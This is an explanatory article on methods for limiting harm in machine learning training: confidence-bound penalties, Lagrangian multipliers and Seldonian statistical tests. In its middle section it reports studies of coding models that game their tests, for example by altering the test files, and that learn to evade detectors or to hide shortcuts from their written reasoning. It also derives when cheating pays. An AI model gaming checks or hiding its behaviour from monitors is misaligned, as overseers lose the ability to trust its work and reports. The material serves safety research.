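The comparison algorithm's safety record comes partly from inaction, since an algorithm that keeps the initial policy cannot make it worse. By the time the comparison algorithm changed the policy in every run, the baseline was mostly safe too. The practical difference was greatest in the first two or three months, when the baseline recommended a new policy whether or not the data supported it, while the comparison algorithm waited for enough evidence. That wait was not much longer than the baseline took to become safe, so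 the test delayed improvement only slightly in this experiment.

The researchers repeated the experiment on all ten of the simulator's adults, with four harm measures and 32 runs of each combination. The comparison algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5% throughout, while the baseline often failed.

One of these harm measures was the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. For the original patient, every alternative policy that improved the reward also increased this time, because the reward gave more weight to avoiding low readings. Even with a year of data, the baseline still increased the time with high blood sugar, whereas the comparison algorithm kept the initial policy in every run. More data had largely fixed the baseline's failures on low blood sugar, which came from noisy estimates, but it could not fix this failure because the reward itself caused it.

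### Was the baseline too weak?

Thomas and colleagues built the baseline by removing the safety constraint from the algorithm it was compared with. The experiment isolates the effect of the constraint but does not compare it with the best available alternative. The baseline did not account for the uncertainty in its estimates, and a careful developer would probably do better. Earlier reinforcement learning methods could already guarantee, with high probability, that a new policy would not lower the reward. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use.

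One natural improvement is to add a margin for uncertainty to the penalty. The developer replaces the measured harm with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true harm is unlikely to exceed:

f̂(θ) − c·(upper bound on h(θ))

In the chatbot example, five harmful outputs in 100 give a 95% upper bound of 10.2% on the harm rate, and the penalty is based on that figure rather than the observed 5%. Fifty in 1,000 give a bound of just over 6%. Using the upper bound reduces the advantage of policies that look safe only because the developer has tested them so little. In the diabetes experiment, it would have counted against alternatives with few matching days.

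But a high enough task score can still make up for the penalty, so a policy with an upper bound of 10.2% can win. To rule this out, the developer has to reject every policy whose upper bound exceeds the 5% limit. With 100 outputs, a policy then passes only if at most one is harmful, because one harmful output gives a bound of 4.7% and two give 6.2%. The probability that a policy with a true harm rate of 8% passes falls from 18% to about 0.2%.

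Choosing among many tested policies weakens even this rule. If the developer tests 100 policies with a true harm rate of 8%, each on its own sample, the probability that at least one passes is about 21%. A 95% bound for each policy therefore does not give 95% confidence in the policy selected. Thomas and colleagues point out that if each unsafe candidate has a probability δ of passing by mistake, the probability of returning an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. The developer can require more confidence for each candidate, as in the diabetes experiment, or choose one candidate and test it on fresh data.

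Stricter tests make it more likely that nothing passes. If the developer splits a 5% probability of failure equally among 100 policies, it would need at least 149 outputs from a policy, none of them harmful, before accepting it. With only 100 outputs per policy, it could not accept any policy, even one with no harmful outputs. The procedure must therefore be able to return no policy, whereas optimising a penalised objective on its own always returns one.

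With these changes, the method has a limit, a confidence level and the option of returning nothing, so it is no longer just a penalty. The penalty can still help in the search for a candidate. One of Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms penalises the gap between groups during training, then tests the resulting line against the limit. A poor penalty coefficient may make the predictions less accurate or cause the algorithm to return nothing, but the probability of returning a line that breaks the limit stays at approximately the level the user chose.

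## Penalising the misbehaviour that a detector can see

Larger samples make it less likely that a harmful policy looks safe by chance, but they do not help with harm that the developer's detector misses. A penalty applies only to misbehaviour that the detector flags. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either because the system misbehaves less or because the detector catches less of its misbehaviour.

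Suppose a coding model cheats in 40 of every 100 attempts and a detector catches 90% of the cheats, so it flags 36 attempts. After more training, the detector flags an average of only 3.6 attempts per 100. The model may now cheat in 4 of every 100 attempts while the detector still catches 90% of the cheats, or it may still cheat in 40 while the detector catches only 9%. The number of flags and the average penalty are the same in both cases.

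### When cheating still pays

Suppose the model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests and 0 when it fails. On a given problem, an honest attempt passes with probability q. A cheat, such as altering the tests, always passes. The detector catches a cheat with probability d, in which case the developer subtracts c points.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | q |
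| Detected cheat | 1 − c |
| Undetected cheat | 1 |

A cheat therefore earns 1 − c·d on average, and cheating pays better than honesty when

c < (1 − q)/d

If the model can solve the problem honestly 80% of the time and the detector catches 90% of cheats, any coefficient above 0.22 gives cheating a lower expected reward than honest work. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, the coefficient must exceed 1.11, or 10 if the detector also catches only 10% of cheats. A coefficient that deters cheating on easy problems can therefore be too small to deter it on hard ones.

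False alarms weaken the penalty further. If the detector also flags honest attempts with probability a, cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work when c·(d − a) < 1 − q. If the detector flags honest and dishonest work equally often, the penalty gives no incentive to be honest, however large the coefficient.

Raising c lowers the reward only for cheats that the detector catches. An undetected cheat still earns 1 − q more than an honest attempt, whatever the value of c. It also earns c more than a detected cheat, so raising c strengthens the incentive to escape detection as well as the incentive to be honest. Whether the model learns to evade the detector or to solve the problems honestly depends partly on what it tries, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces. If undetected cheats are rare at the start of training, the model may learn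 to solve the problems honestly before it finds one.

### Small penalties with an exact detector

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a detector can catch every successful cheat. The model receives a few numbers and must reach a target by arithmetic, using each number once. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. It can pass by solving the puzzle, or cheat by altering the test or the puzzle. The researchers can check the arithmetic against the original puzzle, so they know exactly how often the model cheats.

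They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for passing the test and for correct formatting. By the final evaluation, the model was cheating on more than 96% of puzzles, almost always by changing the test.

In further runs, they subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a cheating pass. Each penalty kept the cheating rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's rate of genuine solutions recovered and kept rising. Written instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster but damaged the model's performance. With the stricter wording, the share of puzzles solved fell to zero.

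These penalties were all below 1, so a cheating pass still received more reward than an honest failure. The calculation above suggests why the penalties could work anyway. With an exact detector (d = 1), cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only on puzzles that the model would solve honestly with a probability below 1 − c, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. As the model gets better at the puzzles, fewer of them fall below this threshold. The calculation would also explain why some cheating remained, since cheating still had the higher expected reward on the hardest puzzles, even after the penalty.

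The benefit carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the same model on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of coding problems, and counted cheats among the solutions that passed the visible tests. As the training penalty rose, the share of these solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. The cheats on HumanEval mostly consisted of writing the expected answers into the program rather than the tampering that the penalty had targeted, so penalising one kind of cheating seems to have reduced another.

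The remaining 15% is well above the 3% that the model showed on HumanEval before any of this training. The rates on these problems are also less certain than those on the puzzles because they come from an AI monitor, which agreed with human labels on 75% to 97% of solutions, depending on the model and the problem set.

In this experiment, removing the cheating examples before the first stage of training worked better than a penalty. The model then almost never cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, the highest share in any condition. Removing them required a reliable check of every example, but only once, on a fixed set.

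### How large a penalty a learned detector needs

In most tasks developers have no exact detector and have to train one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by the open model Qwen3-8B at programming problems. They labelled which attempts took a shortcut, relying mostly on another AI model, GPT-5.4, to judge. They trained small classifiers to recognise shortcuts from Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The labels included shortcuts that failed to pass the tests. This mattered when the model could edit the tests, because most detectors trained only on successful shortcuts then rated attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work.

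The researchers used the detector as a penalty in a setting where the model could read the tests but not change them. The model's main shortcut was to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. The instructions explicitly allowed this, because without permission the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The experiment shows how well a penalty suppresses cheating that the developers have provoked, but its cheating rates do not predict how often a deployed model would cheat.

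The detector gives each attempt a score ψ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R − c·ψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 120 steps. At each step the model made eight attempts at one problem, and the algorithm reinforced attempts that earned more than the group's average. In one set of runs, the researchers added versions of the training problems with a wrong expected answer, which only a shortcut could pass. They tested the resulting models on 60 new problems with correct tests, where GPT-5.4 judged whether each pass was honest.

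They compared their activation detector with a self-report detector. The latter adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that point. These are the results for the runs that included faulty tests, with 16 runs for each combination of detector and coefficient:

| Coefficient c | Cheats among passes, activation detector | Cheats among passes, self-report detector | Honest passes among all attempts, activation detector | Honest passes among all attempts, self-report detector |
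|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

When the coefficient c was small, a cheat could still earn more than an honest failure. An honest failure earns close to 0 if the detector gives it a low score, and a successful cheat earns 1 − c·ψ, where ψ is its detector score. With c = 0.5, a successful cheat earns at least 0.5 whatever its score. With c = 1, a cheat that scores 0.9 earns 0.1, so the algorithm still reinforces it if the other seven attempts are honest failures. With c = 10, the same cheat earns −8, and any cheat that scores above 0.1 earns less than an honest failure with a score near 0.

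With the activation detector and c = 10, cheats made up between 1.4% and 4.7% of passes across the settings tested. In runs without the faulty tests, the share was 1.5% with the better version of this detector, 2.5 percentage points lower than with a self-report detector trained on the same labels (confidence interval 0.8 to 4.3 points). For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 95.9% without a penalty to 4.0% with one.

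The penalty also improved the real quality of the work. Jiang and colleagues kept a set of hidden tests that did not affect the reward. In the runs shown in the table, the share of attempts that were honest and also passed these tests rose from 5.8% without a penalty to 15.6% with the activation detector and c = 10.

Training for longer changed some of these results. Between steps 260 and 360, cheats fell to 0.8% of passes with c = 10 and the better activation detector. With c = 1, they fell to zero with the activation detector but were 50.9% of passes with the self-report detector. A coefficient of 1 is the borderline case in the calculation, because a cheat with the highest possible score then earns as much as an honest failure with a score of zero. Small differences in the scores can therefore determine whether training favours the cheat or the honest failure.

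### Training can change what the detector catches

A large coefficient helps only while the detector still recognises cheats. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple detector based on the words in the submitted files, again with c = 10. They measured its accuracy by how often it gave a cheat a higher score than an honest solution, so 50% is no better than guessing. Among the model's own passing attempts, this figure fell from 96% to 14% by step 240, when the detector usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheats.

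Cheats had returned to 46% of passes in training. The detector gave 339 of 344 cheats a score below 0.5. A developer who flagged only scores above 0.5 would have flagged about 0.7% of passes, assuming no false alarms, while the true rate of cheating was more than sixty times higher. The activation detector, which had no influence on this run, flagged 96% of the cheats.

The detector's accuracy before training gave little warning of how it would perform as a penalty. On stored attempts at problems with read-only tests, it ranked cheats above honest solutions 96.7% of the time. Another simple detector, which uses 22 measured features of the files, did so 97.3% of the time. When the researchers used the second detector as the penalty, they got the opposite result. This detector stayed accurate for the full 240 steps, and cheats made up only 1.2% of passes.

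The risk is greater when a penalty applies to what a model writes about its actions, because the model can change its account and keep taking the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

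During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, from 100 to 126. The number that the model did not mention would rise from 11 to 46, and the number that it did mention would fall from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the reasoning would see a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would see a 61% improvement, although the model was taking 26% more shortcuts.

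In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence is limited to one small run that was not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model trained with such a penalty could keep cheating while its reasoning revealed less of it.

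### From the detected rate to the true rate

The coefficient alone does not explain why some of these penalties worked and others failed. A coefficient of 0.75 was enough with the exact detector in Countdown-Code. A coefficient of 10 worked with the activation detector but failed with the one that used words.

The link between the detector and the misbehaviour seems to matter more. In Countdown-Code, a model can pass only by producing a correct solution or altering a file, and a simple comparison of the files reveals every alteration. The model could therefore avoid the penalty only by cheating less. Few real tasks allow such a check. The activation detector had no access to the hidden tests or the judge during reinforcement learning, but it remained accurate as the model changed. In the Gemini run, the penalty applied to the model's description of its work, which could change without the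 work changing.

If a detector raises no false alarms, the share of outputs that it flags equals the true rate of misbehaviour multiplied by d, the probability that it catches a case. Suppose that it flags 1% of outputs. If it catches 90% of cases, the true rate is 1.1%, and if it catches 10%, the true rate is 10%. A low detected rate therefore does not establish a low true rate unless the developer also knows d for the model as it is after training. (The same difficulty arises when a learned safety filter serves as a constraint instead of a penalty.)

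In all three studies, the researchers could tell whether the penalties had worked because they had a second source of evidence. Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic, Jiang and colleagues used a separate judge, and the Google researchers examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A second source can also be wrong. In an audit of the HACKTRACE labels, a human annotator reviewed 50 attempts that were made with read-only tests and that GPT-5.4 had judged honest, and counted two as shortcuts, both borderline. The audit did not cover the models trained with penalties, but a few missed cases like these could matter when the measured cheating rate is between 1% and 5%.

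A developer can also limit the uncertainty by checking a random sample of the outputs that the detector did not flag. If careful reviewers examine 200 and find no cheats, then at 95% confidence cheats make up at most about 1.5% of the unflagged outputs. If the detector flags 1% of all outputs, the overall rate of cheating is then at most about 2.5%, even if every flagged output is a cheat. This bound does not depend on how well the detector works, but it requires reviewers who can recognise a cheat and a sample drawn from the model after the penalty has had its effect.

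## Weights that adjust until a constraint is met

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty coefficient for harm during training, so a developer who can measure harm does not have to find the coefficient by trial and error. The method raises the coefficient while the policy exceeds the limit on harm and lowers it when harm is below the limit.

### The update rule

The developer first sets the limit. The algorithm then takes one or more training steps to increase

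f(θ) − λ·(h(θ) − limit)

where f is task performance, h is harm and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that usually starts at zero. Next, it measures the harm, updates the weight and goes back to training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(h(θ) − limit))

The step size η sets how much λ changes for a given violation. The maximum keeps λ from falling below zero, where the objective would reward harm.

In the résumé example, a company predicts applicants' aptitude and wants a gap of at most 0.10 between the average errors for two groups. The objective there is a loss, so the algorithm adds λ times the excess gap instead of subtracting it. For any λ below 1, the best line has a gap of 2(1 − λ)/3. With a step size of 1, and the best line found in each round, the first three updates are:

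| Round | λ | Gap | Excess over 0.10 | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.289 | 0.189 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.063 | 0.819 |

The multiplier approaches 0.85, where the gap is exactly 0.10. If the variance of the noise in the résumés increases from 1 to 4, a fixed coefficient of 0.85 leaves a gap of 1.05. The multiplier instead rises to 3.7 and brings the gap back to 0.10 without the company changing anything.

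Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size η is zero. The weight λ then keeps its initial value, and the limit has no effect, because subtracting a constant from the harm does not change which policy scores best. If η is positive, λ can stop changing only when the harm equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the policy is within the limit. The step size therefore affects how training reaches the limit, but not what the limit is. If λ never stops growing, that is often a sign that no policy the system can learn meets the constraint.

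### A test with the same twenty numbers

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two methods on 400 points in a plane, split evenly between two classes. A linear classifier had to label the points while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Without this requirement, the classifier was 99.75% accurate and gave class 0 an average probability of about 50%, so meeting the requirement had to lower accuracy.

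The researchers took zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, and used each of the 20 numbers once as a penalty coefficient and once as a step size. These are some of the results:

| Value | Average probability, fixed penalty | Accuracy, fixed penalty | Average probability, Lagrangian | Accuracy, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 49.98% | 99.75% | 69.96% | 84.25% |
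| 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 50.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |

No coefficient came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five were too small for λ to reach its final value of about 1.83 in 10,000 training steps. The coefficient that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the Lagrangian method, because it pushed the average to 75%, further than required.

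The test shows that a coarse search is much more likely to find a good step size than a good coefficient. It does not show that fixed penalties cannot solve this problem, since a finer grid might well contain a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The problem is also very small, and the algorithm could measure the constraint exactly on all 400 points at every step.

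The Lagrangian method adds little computation per run. The researchers found that it took about 5% longer than a fixed penalty on this task and under 2% longer when training a sparse network. Others have used it on larger problems, such as limiting fairness gaps across 100 subgroups and, in Safe RLHF, limiting the harmfulness of a language model's replies.

### Oscillation and damping

A multiplier can overshoot. In the résumé example, a step size of 3 raises λ to 1.7 after the first update, twice the value required. From the fourth update on, λ alternates between 0.8 and 0.9, and the gap alternates between 0.133 and 0.067. The gap averages 0.10 but exceeds the limit at every second update.

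Overshooting can also occur with smaller steps, because a neural network takes time to respond to a new weight. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the policy exceeds the limit. By the time the harm has fallen to the limit, λ may be far too high, so the policy becomes overcautious until λ falls. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the update to integral control, in which a controller reacts to the sum of past errors. The paper adds terms that react to the current error and its rate of change.

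A simple version of this damping adds one term to the update:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(h_now − limit) + ω·(h_now − h_before))

Suppose a chatbot's harm rate falls from 12% to 8% and the limit is 5%. With η = 20, the ordinary update raises λ by 0.6. With ω = 10, the extra term subtracts 0.4, so λ rises by only 0.2. Because the harm rate is already falling, the damping slows the rise in λ before it overshoots.

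The cosine example, in which no fixed coefficient gives the constrained solution, needs this damping. For every value of λ, the graph of the weighted total is an arch, so training moves away from the solution towards one of the ends. Ramirez and colleagues report that with ordinary updates the process oscillated around the solution or stopped at an end. With strong enough damping, the process reached the solution at every limit they tested.

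Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why damping works. They prove that, when each update of λ goes with a single gradient step of training, the damped method converges to the same solutions as the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. For a limit of 0.5, the total in the cosine example is then

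cos x + λ·(sin x − 0.5) + w·(sin x − 0.5)²

At λ = 0.58 and w = 0, the solution x = π/6 is at the top of the arch. Once w exceeds about 0.77, the squared term bends the graph enough to make π/6 the lowest point nearby. With the multiplier, the squared penalty can bring the harm exactly to the limit, which it cannot do alone. The guarantee is local, so training has to start close enough to a solution, and there may be a better solution elsewhere.

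Damping adds settings to tune, and the evidence on its benefits is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between damped and ordinary multipliers on its own tasks, even after much tuning. According to *LOCU* (2026), when a task had several constraints, only a narrow range of damping settings kept the policy steadily near its limits.

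### When the right weights do not identify the right policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that even well-behaved multipliers may not lead to a usable policy. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base. A policy that tosses a coin at each step solves the problem, but no fixed weights make it the only optimal policy.

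Suppose that the robot earns 1 point per step at the base and that each site has its own multiplier, which sets the points for a step there. The algorithm divides time into long blocks. In each block the robot follows the best policy for the current weights, and afterwards a site's multiplier rises if the robot spent less than a third of the block there and falls if it spent more. With a step size of 0.5, the multipliers can go through this cycle:

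| Block | λ for site 1 | λ for site 2 | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Alternate between the base and site 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | Alternate between the base and site 2 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Alternate between the base and site 1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.05 | Stay at site 2 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.72 | Stay at site 1 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Alternate between the base and site 2 |

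After block 6 the multipliers return to 0.90 and 0.80, and the cycle repeats. Over the six blocks the robot spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result. But in every block it neglects one of the sites completely, so a developer who stopped training at any point and deployed the current policy would have a robot that never visits that site.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, and some technical assumptions hold, then the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The theorem covers the whole changing process, not any one policy it produces.

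They address this by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ, and the policy learns what to do for each. After deployment, the system keeps updating λ from what the robot has actually done, and the policy responds. The multipliers therefore reflect how far the robot has fallen behind at each site.

They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the four requirements. Without the remedy, an algorithm that keeps training has to relearn its behaviour whenever the weights change. In their simulation of the three-place problem, the multiplier for one site passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and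 Consensus* (2026) extends the remedy to groups of agents that communicate to agree on the multipliers.

State augmentation suits requirements on long-run averages, such as visiting each site often enough. It is less suitable for limiting many harms, because the guarantee would allow a system to exceed its harm limit for weeks if it stayed far enough below the limit in other weeks. It also requires measuring the harm after deployment.

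The developer can store the policies from the whole run and pick among them at random, which reproduces the right averages but requires keeping a very large number of networks. Other remedies aim for a single policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suggests letting λ change faster than the policy. In one of the post's simulations, a system had to take a costly action at least half of the time, so the best probability was exactly one half. The probability converged to one half when λ changed quickly and the policy slowly. With the speeds reversed, as in most of the papers that Szepesvári had seen, it kept swinging between 0 and 1. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves bounds for the final policy of a run, using small regularisation terms that discourage abrupt changes. Stopping a run and using its last policy is therefore safe only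 with methods designed for it, or when a single policy is optimal at the final weights.

### Whether constraints reduce to rewards

The robot example is relevant to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is true, a constraint is only a convenient way of describing some reward.

Szepesvári argues that constrained problems are "genuinely different" from ordinary Markov decision processes. An ordinary process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but in a constrained problem every optimal policy may need to choose randomly, for example by having a robot toss a coin. Merging the rewards with the right multipliers then produces an ordinary problem with additional solutions, some of which break the constraint.

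The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect the same winnings from any strategy, including always playing rock. But only the even mixture protects Alice if Bob can change strategy in response. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier corresponds to Bob, and holding it constant removes the pressure that kept the policy balanced.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the conflict to an axiom of expected utility theory called independence. According to this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a half-and-half mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. Constraints can violate it. Suppose a company accepts a harm rate of at most 5% and otherwise wants the most helpful chatbot:

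| Policy | Harm rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60 |
| B | 10% | 90 |
| C (refuses everything) | 0% | 0 |
| Half A, half C | 2.5% | 30 |
| Half B, half C | 5% | 45 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When it mixes each with C, both mixtures meet the limit, and it prefers the one containing B because that one is more helpful. No expected sum of rewards can reproduce this ranking, because the score of a mixture is always the average of the scores of its parts. The reversal violates the independence axiom. A regulator who limits a harm rate does not usually intend to obey that axiom, but someone who considers it essential to rational choice could object to constraints for this reason.

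Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for sequential problems. Suppose the goal is to maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold. A single reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot rank all policies as this goal does, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. The result depends on requiring the reward to match the whole ranking. If the developer only wants one particular non-random policy to be optimal, some reward always achieves that, but writing it down may require already knowing the policy. Skalse and Abate use the stricter requirement because training seldom finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

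These results assume that nothing is added to the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* adds the cost accumulated so far, which lets a penalty depend on whether a run has exceeded its budget. For example, whether an electric car can safely take a detour depends on how much charge it has already used. With the added information, a fixed penalty for every run that exceeds the budget leads to an optimal policy under a limit on the probability of exceeding it. A penalty proportional to the overrun leads to an optimal policy under a limit on the average overrun.

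In both cases, the developer chooses the penalty coefficient and the level of risk follows from it. If each run over the budget instead loses λ times its whole cost, the paper also gives a λ that is large enough to meet a chosen risk level α:

λ ≥ (best reward without a limit − best reward without ever exceeding the budget)/(α × budget)

If the two rewards are 100 and 80, the budget is 10 and α is 5%, a coefficient of 40 is enough. But the developer would have to know both rewards in advance, and the resulting policy might be more cautious than necessary. For a limit on average cost, the paper does not prove that the resulting policy is the best one within the limit. This is difficult because an average depends on all the runs together, while the penalty is calculated for each run separately.

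A penalty on individual runs can still be the better choice when a developer wants to avoid bad runs. *Saute RL* also tracks the safety budget in the state. In a task where a simulated car had to reach goals safely, its average cost during training was 0.22, and the cost was zero at the 99th percentile of runs. The damped Lagrangian method had an average cost of 13.7 and a 99th percentile of 83. The task scores were similar, at 2.81 and 2.91.

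### Convergence on the training data

In practice, the update uses measured harm, so the multiplier λ stops rising once the measurements meet the limit. Ramirez and colleagues note that noise in harm estimates from small batches of examples can keep λ fluctuating. But even if λ settles, the true harm may exceed the limit.

Suppose the company in the résumé example fits its line to 1,000 applicants and the multiplier brings the measured gap to exactly 0.10. Under the example's distributions, the true gap is above 0.10 in half of possible datasets, and in those cases it is typically about 0.14. With 100,000 applicants, the typical excess falls from 0.04 to 0.004, but the true gap still has a one-half probability of exceeding the limit. This is because the method puts the measured gap right at the limit, so sampling error is as likely to put the true gap above it as below.

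To keep the true gap within 0.10 in 95% of datasets, the company would need a measured gap of about 0.068 with 10,000 applicants. The difference between these two limits depends on the sample size and the confidence level, and neither appears in the update rule.

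## Algorithms that must pass a statistical test

The framework that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2017 and extended in 2019 leaves a margin for sampling error, which the Lagrangian method does not. The algorithm returns a policy only if the policy passes a statistical test on data not used in training.

### A problem for the designer

In ordinary machine learning, the user has to prevent harm by adjusting the objective or by restricting the set of policies. This takes statistical skill that a doctor or an admissions officer may not have. Thomas and colleagues give the work to the person who designs the algorithm. The designer's problem is

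find the algorithm a that maximises f(a) subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

where f(a) measures how useful the algorithm's policies are, and each harm measure gᵢ has its own permitted probability of failure δᵢ. Finding the best such algorithm is usually intractable. An algorithm therefore counts as Seldonian if it meets every constraint and merely tries to do well on f.

Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Thomas explains in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that Asimov's robots obey laws that require certainty, so they end up unable to act because they can never be sure that no human will come to harm. Seldon instead reasons about safety in terms of probability.

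The user supplies g and δ but doesn't need to know the value of g for any policy. Nobody can tell which weights in a robot's neural network would lead to an injury, but most people can recognise an injury in a record of what the robot did. In one interface, the user therefore labels each outcome as harmful (1) or acceptable (0) and sets a limit on the probability of a harmful one. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* describes this version, which has the same form as the chatbot example.

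In another interface, the user types an equation. UMass gives the example

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

for a model that predicts which students will get high grades. FN is the false negative rate, the share of students with high grades for whom the model predicted low ones. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines the two. Suppose that, with 95% confidence in both intervals together, the rate is between 20% and 26% for men and between 22% and 28% for women. The difference is then at most 28 − 20 = 8 percentage points, so the model passes. This method also works for quantities such as the ratio of two rates, which have no unbiased estimate that the algorithm could simply average.

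### The procedure

Designers can build Seldonian algorithms in many ways. The simplest has four steps:

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data. The regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues use 20% for the first and 80% for the second.
2. Using only the candidate data, search for the policy with the best task score among those that seem likely to pass the test. This policy is the candidate, θ_c.
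3. Using only the safety data, compute an upper bound U on the candidate's harm measure g(θ_c), at confidence level 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if U is zero or below. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

The prediction in step 2 matters because the policy with the best task score will often fail the test. The algorithm makes this prediction by calculating the bound that the test would produce if the safety data looked like the candidate data. The search tends to pick policies that look safer on the candidate data than they are, so the algorithm also doubles the margin for uncertainty. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the same group, calls this doubling a hack.

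In the chatbot example, suppose the safety test will use 100 outputs and a bound based on Student's t distribution. The doubling lowers the highest measured harm rate that the search accepts on the candidate data from about 2.4% to about 1.3%. This makes the candidate more likely to pass, but it may exclude a more helpful chatbot that would also have passed.

The best way to split the data is an open problem. Too little candidate data leads the search to a poor candidate, while too little safety data makes the bound so loose that even a good candidate fails. The search can also take much more computation than ordinary regression, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem with very large datasets.

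### Computing the upper bound

Thomas and colleagues use two standard bounds. Let n be the number of independent measurements in the safety data. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = sample mean + b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where b is the width of the range in which every measurement must lie. Student's t distribution gives

U = sample mean + t·s/√n

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.66 for 100 measurements at 95% confidence.

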